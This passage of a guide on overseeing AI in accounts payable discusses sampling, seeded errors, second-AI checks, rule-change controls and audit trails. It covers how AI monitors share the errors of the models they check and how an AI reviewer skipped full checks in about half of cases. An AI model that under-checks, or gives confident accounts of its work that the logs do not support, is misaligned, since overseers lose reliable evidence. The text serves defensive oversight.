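A correction can also be right for one invoice but wrong for later ones. Suppose the pump maker uses one box of seals in a trade fair display, and the accountant correctly moves the cost to marketing. If the software learns from this, it may suggest marketing for next month's seals, which go to the assembly line. The software could have the accountant choose whether a correction applies only to this invoice or also to future ones. If it applies to future invoices, the company should check it as it would any other rule change.

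The software gets no corrections for invoices that nobody reviews. In Accounting Today's report, Vic.ai says its AI processes half of a customer's invoices autonomously and that a fifth of the rest need an edit. At the pump maker's volume, staff would correct 1,000 of the 5,000 invoices they see each month and none of the other 5,000. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence on the unseen half, it will keep making it.

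Careless approvals can also reinforce the software's errors if it treats unedited drafts as correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve quickly, developers count those approvals as success, and training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper does not measure whether this happens.

### Pausing and reversing

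Pausing stops the agent from starting new work, and reversing undoes work it has finished. Suppose a clerk finds that the agent has been recording delivery charges as tax. The manager pauses it, but it has already posted 200 invoices that day, and pausing doesn't correct them. An accountant can reverse all 200 entries. If only 15 are wrong, though, she also undoes 185 correct ones and has to post them again without creating duplicates.

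The manager should find out how the pause works before he needs it. The agent might finish the invoice it is working on or leave it half entered, and a half-entered invoice could be processed twice after a restart. If every entry also shows which version of the rules produced it, the accountant can pick out the entries made under the faulty version.

After a three-day pause, the pump maker would have 1,500 invoices waiting, and some would be overdue. Somebody has to be able to process the urgent ones by hand.

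### Mistakes that repeat

A reviewer who approves a wrong account miscodes one invoice. A wrong rule may take a minute to write, but if it applies to 5% of the pump maker's invoices, it miscodes 500 a month, or 25 each working day, until someone notices. After three months, staff have 1,500 invoices to correct. At five minutes each, that takes 125 hours and costs $6,000.

A good rule applies to every invoice it covers, so it also prevents errors that reviewers would miss. Suppose the software wrongly books freight charges to production materials on 60 invoices a month. Reviewers who catch 60% of these errors correct 36 and miss 24, and they have to repeat the work the next month. One correct rule would prevent all 60 errors each month.

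How long a wrong rule lasts depends partly on how many invoices it affects. Suppose staff check 20 random invoices a day and catch 60% of the errors they see. If the rule affects 5% of invoices, they have a 46% chance of catching at least one of its errors on the first day and a 95% chance within five days. If it affects only ten invoices a month, the chance is 6% within five days and about 21% within a month. A narrow rule for one unusual supplier can therefore stay wrong for a long time, though it does less damage each month.

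A clerk with a queue to clear may also fix one invoice and move on without finding the rule behind the error. The pump maker could ask clerks to search for other invoices with the same fault whenever they correct something the software had rated high-confidence.

### What experienced users of a coding agent do

There is some evidence that people move from reviewing to steering as they get used to an agent, but it comes from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

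Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users stopped it in about 9%. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

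That reading is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise may come from people learning how to turn this off. People who reach 750 sessions may have been readier to trust the agent from the start. They may also give it harder tasks, where it needs more help. Not every interruption is oversight. About a third supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't measure whether users caught more errors.

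There are other reasons to doubt that payments will follow the same pattern. A programmer can run the code, see whether it works and compare versions before releasing anything. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in finance may take considerable effort, which could make trust grow more slowly. For example, a clerk has to ask the warehouse whether 20 seals arrived. She may also never see the agent at work, and so have no chance to interrupt it, because products like Microsoft's run in the background.

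Anthropic also found that its agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. It is similarly useful for an invoicing agent to ask when it can't identify a supplier, but it can't ask about an error it hasn't recognised.

Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, because they add friction without necessarily making anything safer. For coding small invoices, this is consistent with the calculations in earlier sections. Payment release is different, because it is too late to interrupt the system once the money has gone.

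### Controlling changes to the rules

A change to a rule can do more harm than a wrong invoice, so it deserves at least as much checking. In Emett's example of the agent that posts reconciliations by itself, changing the threshold requires joint approval, sampling, a record of the evidence and continued monitoring of the model. Emett would apply similar controls to written instructions and other settings.

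The manager's instruction to code everything from the seals supplier to production materials shows how this could work. The pump maker first needs a process owner, a named person with authority over how the process and its AI are set up and run, in this case the accounts payable manager. Without an owner, an instruction can outlast the reason for it, because the clerk who asked for it has left and nobody else feels entitled to delete it.

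Keeping rule-setting separate from approval and review guards against fraud as well as error. An employee who could change the settings alone might let invoices from a friend's company skip review without handling any of them herself. At the pump maker, the manager writes the rule, the finance director approves it and an accountant checks the results. A company with two people in finance could ask its outside accountant to check the results.

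Before anyone approves the rule, the manager runs it on past invoices. Suppose the supplier sent 24 invoices over the past two years, and the rule would change the account on three. All three were for gloves, which accountants had booked to safety supplies. The manager rewrites the rule to cover only seals from this supplier. The finance director should see the list of invoices that would change, because the original rule seemed sensible from its wording alone.

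Testing a rule on past invoices has limits. If accountants coded those invoices wrongly, a bad rule can pass by repeating their mistakes. The test also can't cover products the supplier hasn't sold yet. And because an agent may give different answers to the same question, the manager should run the test more than once.

After the change, the accountant should check a sample of only the invoices that the rule has affected. If the rule gets every one of them wrong and she catches 60% of errors, checking five leaves about a 1% chance that she misses the problem, assuming her misses are independent. They won't be independent if she shares the manager's wrong idea about the account, and she could then check every affected invoice without noticing the error.

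The company also needs to be able to reverse a rule change, so it keeps the old version and decides beforehand what would make it switch back, such as two errors in the first 20 invoices. One person should be able to tighten control immediately by pausing the agent, raising the threshold or adding a supplier to the list, but loosening control should require two people. Tightening has drawbacks, such as the two-day delay at the shared services centre, but it is usually easier to undo than loosening.

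If two people spend half an hour each on a change, the procedure costs $48. Preventing one mistake like the $6,000 one would pay for 125 changes. Minor changes, such as adding a supplier to a watch list, don't need the full procedure with its test on two years of invoices.

### Changes that nobody in the company makes

A rule can go wrong without anyone editing it. In one of Emett's cases, an accounting team used AI to estimate and record accruals for costs not yet billed, based on the pattern of past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI missed the change and failed to record the monthly cost. The team found the gap when it compared the month's figures with what it expected. The close took longer, and the accounts needed an adjustment the following month.

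Reviewing individual results would not have helped, because the AI had not produced one for the missing cost. Suppose the pump maker's electricity costs $9,000 a month and the supplier starts billing quarterly. Without accruals, the accounts show no electricity cost for two months and then $27,000 in the third. Every entry the AI has made is correct, so only someone who expects $9,000 a month will notice that one is missing.

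The team in Emett's case added alerts for changes in billing patterns, had the controller review the accrual rules at every close, and set limits on how far the figures could differ from expectations before a person had to investigate. The limits don't depend on anyone predicting how the rule will fail.

Software suppliers also change their products. In another of Emett's cases, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in contracts, and an update to the vendor's text recognition made it less accurate. The team restored the earlier version within 24 hours of noticing, but it was checking quarterly, so the worse version could have been in use for up to three months before then. The pump maker should ask its vendors for notice of updates and rerun its test invoices after each one. It should also ask whether it can go back to an earlier version, because some online products don't allow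 this.

Emett doesn't name the organisations in these cases. They explain how such failures happen but say nothing about how common they are.

### How the jobs change

As AI takes over routine invoices, clerks spend more of their time on exceptions and on the rules that produce them. In *The CFO’s Playbook for the Human + AI Workforce*, KPMG expects accounts payable accountants to shift from matching invoices to managing exceptions, and some finance staff to move into configuring and refining AI tools. KPMG, which sells advice on this kind of change, also predicts that AI will automate 80% of finance tasks within three years, but it doesn't show how it reached that figure.

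James Agius, controller at the online platform Skool, described a more extreme version in a webinar reported by Controllers Council and sponsored by the software company Ramp. He said he runs Skool's finance function alone with a set of AI agents, and that his job "has gone from doing to reviewing". When he came back from a two-week holiday, software had coded, approved and recorded more than 2,000 transactions. He had 67 left to categorise, which took about half an hour.

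The saving is large, but the account leaves out how many of the 2,000 were wrong. Agius has one agent review the work of the others and keeps some approval steps for people. But someone who both configures the agents and checks their work has no colleague to spot his mistakes, a problem that separating the two jobs is meant to solve.

The change may be hardest for people at the start of their careers. Ramp's controller, Melissa Montgomery, said in the same webinar that junior staff become reviewers far earlier than they would have ten years ago. KPMG says the old entry-level jobs will disappear. A junior who has never coded an invoice has less to compare the AI's suggestion with, and the junior accountants in Choi and Xie's study were already more likely to accept uncertain suggestions. The pump maker could have new clerks code invoices without AI for their first few months. They would be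 slower at first but would learn which accounts people confuse and why.

### Keeping skills in use

Experienced staff can also lose skills. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years, its accountants had used software that automated the accounting for fixed assets, such as machinery. When the firm dropped the software to simplify its IT systems, it found that its accountants had forgotten how to do the work by hand and had to relearn it on the job.

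The researchers trace the loss of skill to a vicious circle. Accountants relied on the software, became complacent, and paid less attention to the work, to tax rules and to the results. That left them less able to manage without the software, so they relied on it more. One accountant recalled checking the results only approximately and mostly trusting them. Staff and managers may not notice such a loss while the software is running. This matters for oversight because accountants need much the same skill to spot the software's mistakes as to do the work themselves.

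The study covers one firm and draws on 25 interviews, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before and after. Fixed assets are also harder to account for than most invoices, because that country's tax rules differ from its accounting rules. The closest task in accounts payable is probably deciding whether to record an invoice as equipment or as an expense, which is harder to relearn than coding an invoice for a box of seals.

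Some lost skills don't matter. Nobody at the pump maker needs to type 500 invoices a day again. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that losing obsolete skills is part of the benefit of automation. They worry about the skills people still need because they remain accountable for the result. At the pump maker, those include choosing accounts, comparing a purchase order with a delivery record and judging whether a price is reasonable.

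The usual remedy is practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. If each of three clerks at the pump maker codes ten invoices a week without seeing the AI's suggestions, at five minutes per invoice, this takes each clerk three hours and twenty minutes a month and costs $480 for all three. The company also gets 120 independent answers a month to compare with the AI's. The practice should include some difficult invoices, because coding only routine ones, such as rent bills, won't keep clerks prepared for exceptions.

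No study cited here tests how much practice is enough, or whether it raises the catch rate. The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. It replies that search engines return results for people to evaluate, while agents take actions that people have to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Practice costs the pump maker $480 a month, so it can afford to practise before the question is settled.

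### Whether people will mostly review

Several software vendors at a technology showcase for management accountants told Accounting Today that they expect reviewing to remain the main human task. A consultant from BILL estimated that the software had already done 90% to 95% of the work by the time a person looked at an invoice. KPMG wants a named human reviewer for every output of an agent.

The same vendors are reducing how much people review. A Ramp consultant said customers' teams were growing comfortable enough to accept recommendations without checking them line by line. Vic.ai lets customers send high-confidence invoices straight to approval, bypassing the accounts payable team. KPMG's rule would also be hard to apply at the pump maker, where 7,000 invoices a month skip review, because anyone the company named beside one of those invoices would not have looked at it.

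The vendors are probably right for now if the work is measured in hours. Reviewing 3,000 invoices a month at five minutes each takes 250 hours, while maintaining the rules might take the manager 16. Even if better software cut the queue to 500 invoices, reviewing them would take about 42 hours, and probably longer because the remaining invoices would be harder.

Those 16 hours still affect all 10,000 invoices, including the ones nobody reviews. But rule maintenance is easy to postpone, because a rule that needs changing doesn't appear in anyone's queue. The pump maker should set aside the manager's two days each month, even when invoices are waiting.

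## Testing whether the oversight works

The pump maker can't tell from its approval log how many errors its reviewers miss. Suppose staff review 3,000 invoices in a month and reject 30. The log shows a 99% approval rate whether the AI got 30 invoices wrong or 150. The reviewers may have caught every error in the first case, but in the second they missed at least 120.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. It suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's error rate. At an error rate of 5%, about 150 out of 3,000 outputs would be wrong, so 30 rejections would be far too few. But this comparison works only if the company measures the error rate independently of the reviewers' rejections.

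### Re-performing a random sample

The pump maker should start with the 7,000 invoices a month that skip review, because nobody has looked at them. Each month, the software picks 300 of them at random, and an accountant redoes the AI's work using the invoice, the order and the warehouse record. She records her answers before she sees the AI's. At five minutes per invoice, this takes 25 hours and costs $1,200 a month.

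If she finds no errors, Lonkar's formula puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If 1% of invoices were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same limit by dividing 3 by the sample size. One error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%. With a limit of 1%, up to 70 of the 7,000 invoices each month could still be wrong.

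The accountant can miss errors too. If she catches 60% of them, a clean sample shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. Lonkar recommends having two people check critical fields independently, with a third settling any disagreement. The pump maker could do this for amounts and bank accounts.

A random sample may also miss a problem that affects only one supplier. If the AI gets all 40 of a supplier's monthly invoices wrong, the sample has about a one in six chance of missing them all. If there are extra checks on new suppliers or changed rules, the accountant should leave them out of the error rate, because those invoices aren't typical.

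### Sampling by count or by value

The sample of 300 gives every invoice the same chance of selection. Auditors often use monetary unit sampling instead, which gives every dollar the same chance. In an example from HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to audit software, a $1,000 item is four times as likely to be selected as a $250 one.

Suppose the 7,000 invoices consist of 6,800 for $250 and 200 for $4,250, a total of $2.55 million. If every invoice is equally likely to be chosen, a sample of 300 would include about nine of the larger ones. To sample by value, the software lists the invoices with a running total, starts at a random point within the first $8,500, and selects the invoice containing that dollar and every 8,500th dollar after it. Each $4,250 invoice then has a one in two chance of selection and each $250 invoice a one in 34 chance, so the sample has about 100 large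 invoices and 200 small ones.

A sample by count with no errors puts an upper limit on the share of invoices that are wrong, while a sample by value with no errors puts an upper limit on the amount overstated. Here that limit is about 1% of the total, or $25,500, assuming that no invoice is overstated by more than its recorded amount. Sampling by value is less useful for finding understated amounts, because an invoice for $5,400 that the AI has recorded as $540 is only a tenth as likely to be selected as it should be. It also rarely selects a fake invoice for $490. The pump maker could sample by count each month and by value once a quarter.

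Neither sample can find an invoice that the AI never recorded.

### Seeding errors

A seeded error is a known error that the company places among real items to measure what share of errors reviewers catch, and removes before it takes effect. At the pump maker, an accountant outside the review team copies 40 recent invoices, changes one thing in each, and adds two a day to the review queue. She might multiply an amount by ten, choose the wrong account, or duplicate an invoice with a hyphen added to its number.

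If reviewers catch 26 of the 40 seeded errors, the catch rate is 65%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%. Narrowing it to five percentage points either way would take about 350 seeded errors.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of the genuine errors that got through:

errors that existed = genuine errors found ÷ catch rate

If reviewers found 130 genuine errors in the same month, there were about 200 in total (130 ÷ 0.65), and about 70 passed. The ends of the interval give a range of about 37 to 130 for the number that passed. Someone also has to confirm that the 130 were errors. If 30 were correct invoices that clerks had rejected, the estimate falls to about 154 errors, of which about 54 passed.

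The estimate is accurate only if the seeded errors were as hard to spot as the genuine ones. If reviewers catch 65% of seeded errors but only 40% of genuine ones, there were 325 genuine errors and 195 got through. The seeded errors must also have the same mix of types as the genuine ones. Reviewers who catch 19 of 20 seeded wrong amounts but only 7 of 20 seeded duplicates still catch 26 of 40 overall, or 65%. If most genuine errors are duplicates, far more than the estimated 70 got through.

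These seeded errors go straight into the review queue, so they test only the reviewers. To test the whole process, the accountant can email faulty invoices to the mailbox that the AI reads. If she emails 20, the AI refers 12 to the reviewers and they catch 8, then the reviewers caught two thirds of the faulty invoices they saw and the whole process caught 40%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring oversight this way at AI developers, where software monitors AI agents and refers possible problems to people. According to the paper, nobody has published such a test of those reviewers.

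### Whether seeded errors resemble real ones

Airports use this method on a large scale. Their X-ray systems sometimes add an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and record whether the security officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who caught more of the fake items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study that the paper describes found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

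This is good evidence that seeding can distinguish better reviewers from worse ones. It doesn't show that people catch the same share of fake and real items, which the estimate of 70 requires.

Fake items may be easier to catch if they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of the X-ray images containing fake items. After adjusting for how they chose the images, the researchers found that about a third had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The officers at that airport caught 88% of fake items, but they may have noticed some of them because they looked fake. A seeded invoice can also be recognizable as fake, for instance if its number is out of sequence or no email came with it.

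According to *Blind testing in firearms*, forensic examiners may behave differently when they know that a case is a test, which can make them look more accurate than they are. The Houston Forensic Science Center disguises test cases as real ones and sends them through its normal workflow (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). The pump maker should tell its clerks that it seeds errors, as the airport did, but not which invoices contain them.

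Seeding may improve reviewing, because people are better at finding things that turn up more often. The catch rate measured during a month of seeding could therefore be higher than the rate in months without it.

Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake items per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and by their formula that takes about 170 items. If three clerks share 40 seeded errors a month, each needs more than a year to see that many. The pump maker can therefore use the monthly result to judge its process, but not to judge individual clerks.

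### Keeping seeded invoices from being paid

A test that sends money to a stranger is worse than no test. The pump maker can use several safeguards:

- The software gives each seeded invoice a mark that reviewers can't see, and the payment program refuses any invoice with that mark.
- Any false bank account on a seeded invoice is one that the company itself owns, so a payment that slips through comes back.
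- The accountant keeps a register of seeded invoices. Before each payment release, someone else confirms that every one is either still in review or out of the system.
- The software removes the invoice as soon as the clerk approves, rejects or queries it, and shows her the error. This also saves her from phoning a supplier about an invoice it never sent.
- The person who creates seeded invoices can't release payments. Otherwise "it was only a test" would be a convenient excuse for a fraudulent invoice.

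At the airport, the officer has to examine the bag again without the fake item, in case it also contains a real one. Similarly, if the accountant alters a genuine invoice instead of a copy, the original has to go back into the queue, or the supplier won't get paid. The company should also keep seeded invoices out of the ledger and out of the history that the AI learns from.

Creating a seeded invoice might take ten minutes and reviewing it five, so 40 would cost $480 a month.

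### Signals from outside the process

Some errors show up only when someone outside the process compares the company's payments with other records. A statement from a supplier lists the invoices the supplier has sent and the payments it has received, so it can reveal an invoice the AI never recorded. It may also show a credit balance, which often means the company has paid too much. Each month, the pump maker could request statements from its ten largest suppliers and 20 others chosen at random.

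A recovery audit searches past payments for money the company can reclaim. *Continuous Monitoring* (Richmond Office of the City Auditor, 2026) describes a similar search in Richmond, Virginia, which had processed about 237,000 invoices in two years. The auditors looked for invoices with different numbers but the same supplier, date and amount, and for invoices with the same number and amount that the city had paid to different suppliers. They found 5,249 such invoices, followed up on 204 and confirmed 50 as duplicates.

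The city had not known about 27 of these duplicate payments, worth $151,730. It had already recovered the money for the other 23, including a $5.09 million wire sent twice. It had therefore dealt with 97% of the duplicates by value but less than half by count. In one of the 23 cases, the supplier had noticed the duplicate and deducted it from another department's bill, and the department that had overpaid learned of this only from the review.

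The auditors also found that staff had cancelled three duplicate payments before they cleared the bank, but the software had reissued them the same day. The pump maker should therefore check each correction against the bank statement before it considers the error closed.

A low yield from such a search is hard to interpret, as is a low rejection rate. The Virginia Department of Accounts' *Annual Report on the Commonwealth's Recovery Audit Program* (2026) reports that a contractor recovered only $173,300 in duplicate payments from the state's 2007 spending. The contractor credited the state's good procedures. That may be right, but a poor search would also have found little. The state has had no recovery audit since the contract expired at the end of 2008, so the result can't be used to judge its current payments.

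Reversals and complaints are easier to collect. Emett recommends tracking trends in errors and reversals. A rise can mean that the AI is making more mistakes or that accountants are finding more of them, so the company should compare it with the results of the random sample. It should also count each error in the month when the AI processed the invoice. If complaints take six weeks to arrive, last month's error count will be too low.

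Errors that suppliers and accountants find later can also show that the seeded errors were too easy to catch. If reviewers were estimated to have missed 70 errors in March, and suppliers and accountants later find 100 in those invoices, the estimate was too low. Finding only 15 wouldn't show that it was too high, because coding errors and overpayments often go unreported.

### Having a second AI check the first

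A second AI can check all 7,000 unreviewed invoices, a job that would take people too long. It reads each invoice without seeing the first AI's answer, and the software sends any invoice they disagree on to a person. A 2% disagreement rate would add 140 reviews a month, or seven per working day.

As with two human approvers, the check works only when the two AIs make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 2% of 10,000 invoices wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about four invoices. If the second AI repeats half of the first one's errors, the two agree on 100 wrong answers and nobody reviews them.

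Research suggests that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or have the same developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three developers answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among people. The correlation may be lower for reading invoices, because in forecasting a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong at once.

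Two invoicing AIs would also rely on the same evidence, even if they came from different developers. Both may learn from the same badly coded invoices or accept the same convincing fake. The pump maker could have the second AI use the order and the warehouse record to work out what the company owes. Ordinary software could then compare that amount with the invoice.

Litvak (2026) got a more encouraging result in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. He didn't count false alarms, which add up when a company combines several systems.

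The instructions to the second AI also matter. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that contained at most one wrong figure. With one lookup in the source, it caught about a third of the errors, and with nine it caught them all. But when it could decide how much to check and was told that 5% of drafts were wrong, it checked every line only 54% of the time, although a full check was slightly cheaper on average. The pump maker should specify which records the second AI must open for every invoice, and test it on the same seeded errors as the clerks.

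People should still sample invoices on which both AIs agree. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the US food assistance programme, comparing an AI that flagged all detectable errors with one that flagged 60% of them. When people reviewed only flagged cases, the number of jurisdictions that met their target fell from 21 to 17 with the weaker AI. When people also reviewed some unflagged cases, it fell from 27 to 25. These results depend on assumed catch rates, but they show how reviewing unflagged cases can make up for some of what an AI check misses.

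### A monthly report

The pump maker can put the results on one page. The finance director and the accounts payable manager agree on the triggers before they see any results, because they could be tempted to relax a limit after missing it.

| Measure | This month | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 300 unreviewed invoices | 1 | Five errors, or total losses above $2,000 | Raise the confidence threshold for the affected type of invoice, so that people review more of them |
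| Seeded errors caught | 26 of 40 | Fewer than 20 | Have a second person review the largest invoices, and look for the cause in the queue and the screens |
| Genuine errors that passed review (estimate) | 70 | More than 130 | Find out which types pass most often and add a software check for them |
| Disagreements between the two AIs that were real errors | 18 of 140 | Ten with the same cause | Pause the AI for those invoices and correct the rule |
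| Payments to a wrong bank account | 0 | One | Pause all payments to new or changed accounts |
| Seeded invoices missing from the register | 0 | One | Hold the payment batch and stop seeding |

The first trigger allows for chance variation. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 contains five or more errors in only about one month in fifty. If the rate rises to 2%, the sample contains that many in about seven months out of ten, so the company would probably notice within two months. The $2,000 limit is the earlier review cut-off of $6.67 per invoice, multiplied by 300. A single expensive error can exceed it, so the manager should first check whether similar invoices carry the same risk.

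This month's single error doesn't justify any change. It suggests about 23 wrong invoices among the 7,000, although the true number could be as high as 110.

Good results in one month's sample don't justify lowering the threshold, because the sample contains none of the invoices that a lower threshold would let through. Before the company lowers it to release another 250 invoices a month, the accountant could re-perform every invoice in that band for two months. If the AI's drafts of all 500 are correct, the error rate in that band is probably below 0.6%.

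The random sample and the seeded errors together cost $1,680 a month, compared with $12,000 for reviewing 3,000 invoices. A smaller company could re-perform 100 invoices a month and combine three months' results, but might take most of a year to notice the same rise in errors.

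## Keeping a record that an auditor can follow

The monthly tests show how often errors get through, but to find out why one did, the pump maker needs a record of how that invoice was handled. An audit trail is a record that lets someone else reconstruct what happened, who or what did it, when, and on what evidence. It has to make sense to an auditor who arrives ten months later, when the clerk has left and the vendor has updated the software several times.

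### An invoice paid twice

Suppose the pump maker orders 1,200 pump housings at $80 each, in two deliveries of 600. The first delivery arrives in February, and the pump maker pays the supplier's $48,000 invoice for it, number CF-2208. In March the supplier changes its billing software, which sends the same invoice again as CF2208, without the hyphen, and the pump maker pays that too. At the end of the month, the supplier's statement shows a $48,000 credit, so an accountant opens the record of the second copy.

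| What the record holds | Entry for the second copy |
|---|---|
| Source file | Original PDF, from an email of 16 March, 09:12 |
| Extracted values and confidence scores | Number CF2208 (99%); date 9 February (99%); total $48,000 (99%); delivery note 3107 (98%) |
| Model and configuration | Invoice model 4.2; settings version 31 |
| Rules applied | Exact duplicate check: no match. Near-duplicate check: score 91%, alert threshold 95%, no alert |
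| Matching evidence | Purchase order 5512; delivery note 3188 of 13 March for 600 housings; quantity and price agree |
| Human actions | Head of production opened the order and delivery record, and approved on 17 March, 14:05. Two named releasers approved the batch on 20 March, 10:30 and 10:52 |
| Overrides and reasons | None |
| Payment | $48,000 on 20 March, bank reference 884120 |

The software matched the second copy to the second delivery, which the supplier hadn't billed yet. The head of production saw that another 600 housings had arrived. But the invoice refers to delivery note 3107, from February, and the match used note 3188. The record contains both numbers, but no rule compared them.

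The settings version points to another cause. The near-duplicate check scores how likely an invoice is to repeat an earlier one and alerts a person if the score exceeds a threshold. According to the settings history, the accounts payable manager raised that threshold from 85% to 95% on 14 January, giving the reason "too many false alerts". At the old setting, a score of 91% would have triggered an alert.

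The pump maker lets one person raise a confidence threshold without a second approval, because that normally sends more invoices to people. Raising this threshold had the opposite effect, and nobody else approved the change. An entry reading "threshold raised to 95%" would have looked like extra caution. The settings history should therefore name the threshold and show whether the change leads to more checking or less.

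The accountant can use the record to decide which other invoices to check, although it doesn't prove that an alert would have stopped the payment. A clerk used to false alerts might have dismissed it. Suppose 140 invoices have scored between 85% and 95% since 14 January. Checking them at five minutes each would take less than 12 hours and cost $560. The accountant can find them only because the software kept the scores of invoices it didn't flag. An entry that read "duplicate check passed" would have been accurate, but she couldn't have used it to find them.

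The overrides row is empty here. For the seals invoice, it would record that a clerk changed the account from office supplies to production materials, and her reason. For processes with a significant impact, Emett also recommends logging the prompts, the standing instructions to the model, its parameters and any plug-ins it used.

### Why the AI's explanation is not proof

Suppose the accountant asks the agent why it passed the second copy of an invoice, and it replies, "I compared this invoice with the supplier's earlier invoices and found no duplicate." A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by producing words that plausibly follow. It doesn't look up the calculation behind its earlier result. The explanation may be right, but it can sound just as convincing when it's wrong, even if the agent wrote it when it passed the invoice.

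The accounting system's own log is better evidence, because it shows which files the agent opened and what each check returned. Here it might show that the agent received "no alert" from the duplicate check and never opened CF-2208.

The accountant can also rerun the invoice under settings versions 30 and 31. If only version 30 produces an alert, the change in settings explains why there was none in March. As with tests of a new rule, she should run any step that involves the AI model more than once, if the vendor still offers that version of the model.

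The auditor can also test the software by changing one fact at a time. If she alters the delivery note number on a test copy and the match still succeeds, the software isn't using that number, even if the agent's output lists it as checked. She can find out whether the company owed the money by comparing the two invoices, the order and the delivery notes herself, without knowing how the AI reasoned.

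Auditors already treat people's explanations with similar caution. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing US-listed companies. Its standard on auditing internal control, *AS 2201* (2007), ranks four ways to test a control by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people about the control, watching it in use, inspecting documents, and performing it again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. The standard was written with human staff in mind, but an AI's account of its own work hardly deserves more weight than an employee's.

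An explanation can still tell the accountant where to look if it names a record, such as delivery note 3188.

### Whose name is in the log

An agent needs its own account in every system it uses. If it worked under a clerk's login, the log would record its actions as hers, and an auditor couldn't tell her decisions from the software's. She could also blame the agent for a payment she had made herself.

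Accounting software enforces segregation of duties through user accounts. If the agent used the head of production's login to collect documents, it would also have her authority to approve up to $50,000. If the agent has its own account, the company can let it draft invoices and nothing else, and can pause it without locking out an employee. Agents with different jobs should have separate accounts, each with a named owner.

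ApprovalMax's customers didn't want any record to list ApprovalMax's AI as the approver, which makes sense because it can't approve anything. If software approves small invoices automatically, a person's name in the approval field would be false.

The people and agents whose actions are logged must not be able to change the log. A dishonest employee could delete evidence of fraud, and an agent with broad access could accidentally remove entries while clearing out old files. The system's administrator is also a risk. The accounting system, rather than the agent, should therefore write the entries and immediately copy them to a store where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. Someone outside the finance team should run that store. If an entry is wrong, staff add a correction and leave the original in place.

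Software can also make tampering visible by giving each entry a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code. If somebody later alters an entry, the codes no longer match. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate every code, so the company should send the latest code each day to someone else, such as its outside accountant. These measures protect entries after they are recorded, but don't show whether they were accurate in the first place.

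### Relying on the AI or repeating its work

How much documentation the company should keep about the AI depends partly on whether it relies on the AI in its internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that give reasonable assurance that its accounts are reliable. Under Emett's guidance for COSO, a company relies on AI when management depends on the AI's output as part of the evidence that one of these controls is well designed or works in practice.

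In Emett's example of reliance, AI matches ledger entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting using only the AI's output. The company then has to:

- document the prompt, the configuration and the model version;
- explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions;
- keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation.

In the example of non-reliance, the AI suggests matches, but the person responsible for the control re-performs the match on all or a sample of the items and documents her review and approval. The company may then need proportionately less evidence about the AI.

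An accountant can approve the seals invoice by relying on the AI's "matched" label, or by opening the order and the warehouse record and comparing the quantities herself. Both approvals look the same in a log that records only the click, so the log should also show what she opened.

Allowing a sample makes the distinction less clear than it looks. The pump maker re-performs 300 of the 7,000 invoices that skip review each month. For the other 6,700, the company still relies on the AI, though the sample gives it some reason to do so. Keeping the fuller record for all 7,000 would be safer and would take little work, because software creates it automatically.

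KPMG (2026) notes that COSO's frameworks go through a formal process to set authoritative expectations, while guidance like this only helps companies apply them. Emett also calls the definition of reliance a working definition. An auditor may therefore ask for more than the guidance covers.

### What auditors of US-listed companies must obtain

*AS 2201* applies when an auditor gives an opinion on a company's internal control as well as its accounts. Many smaller listed companies don't need the opinion on internal control. The standard has no separate rules for AI, and amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 don't change its requirements for testing controls.

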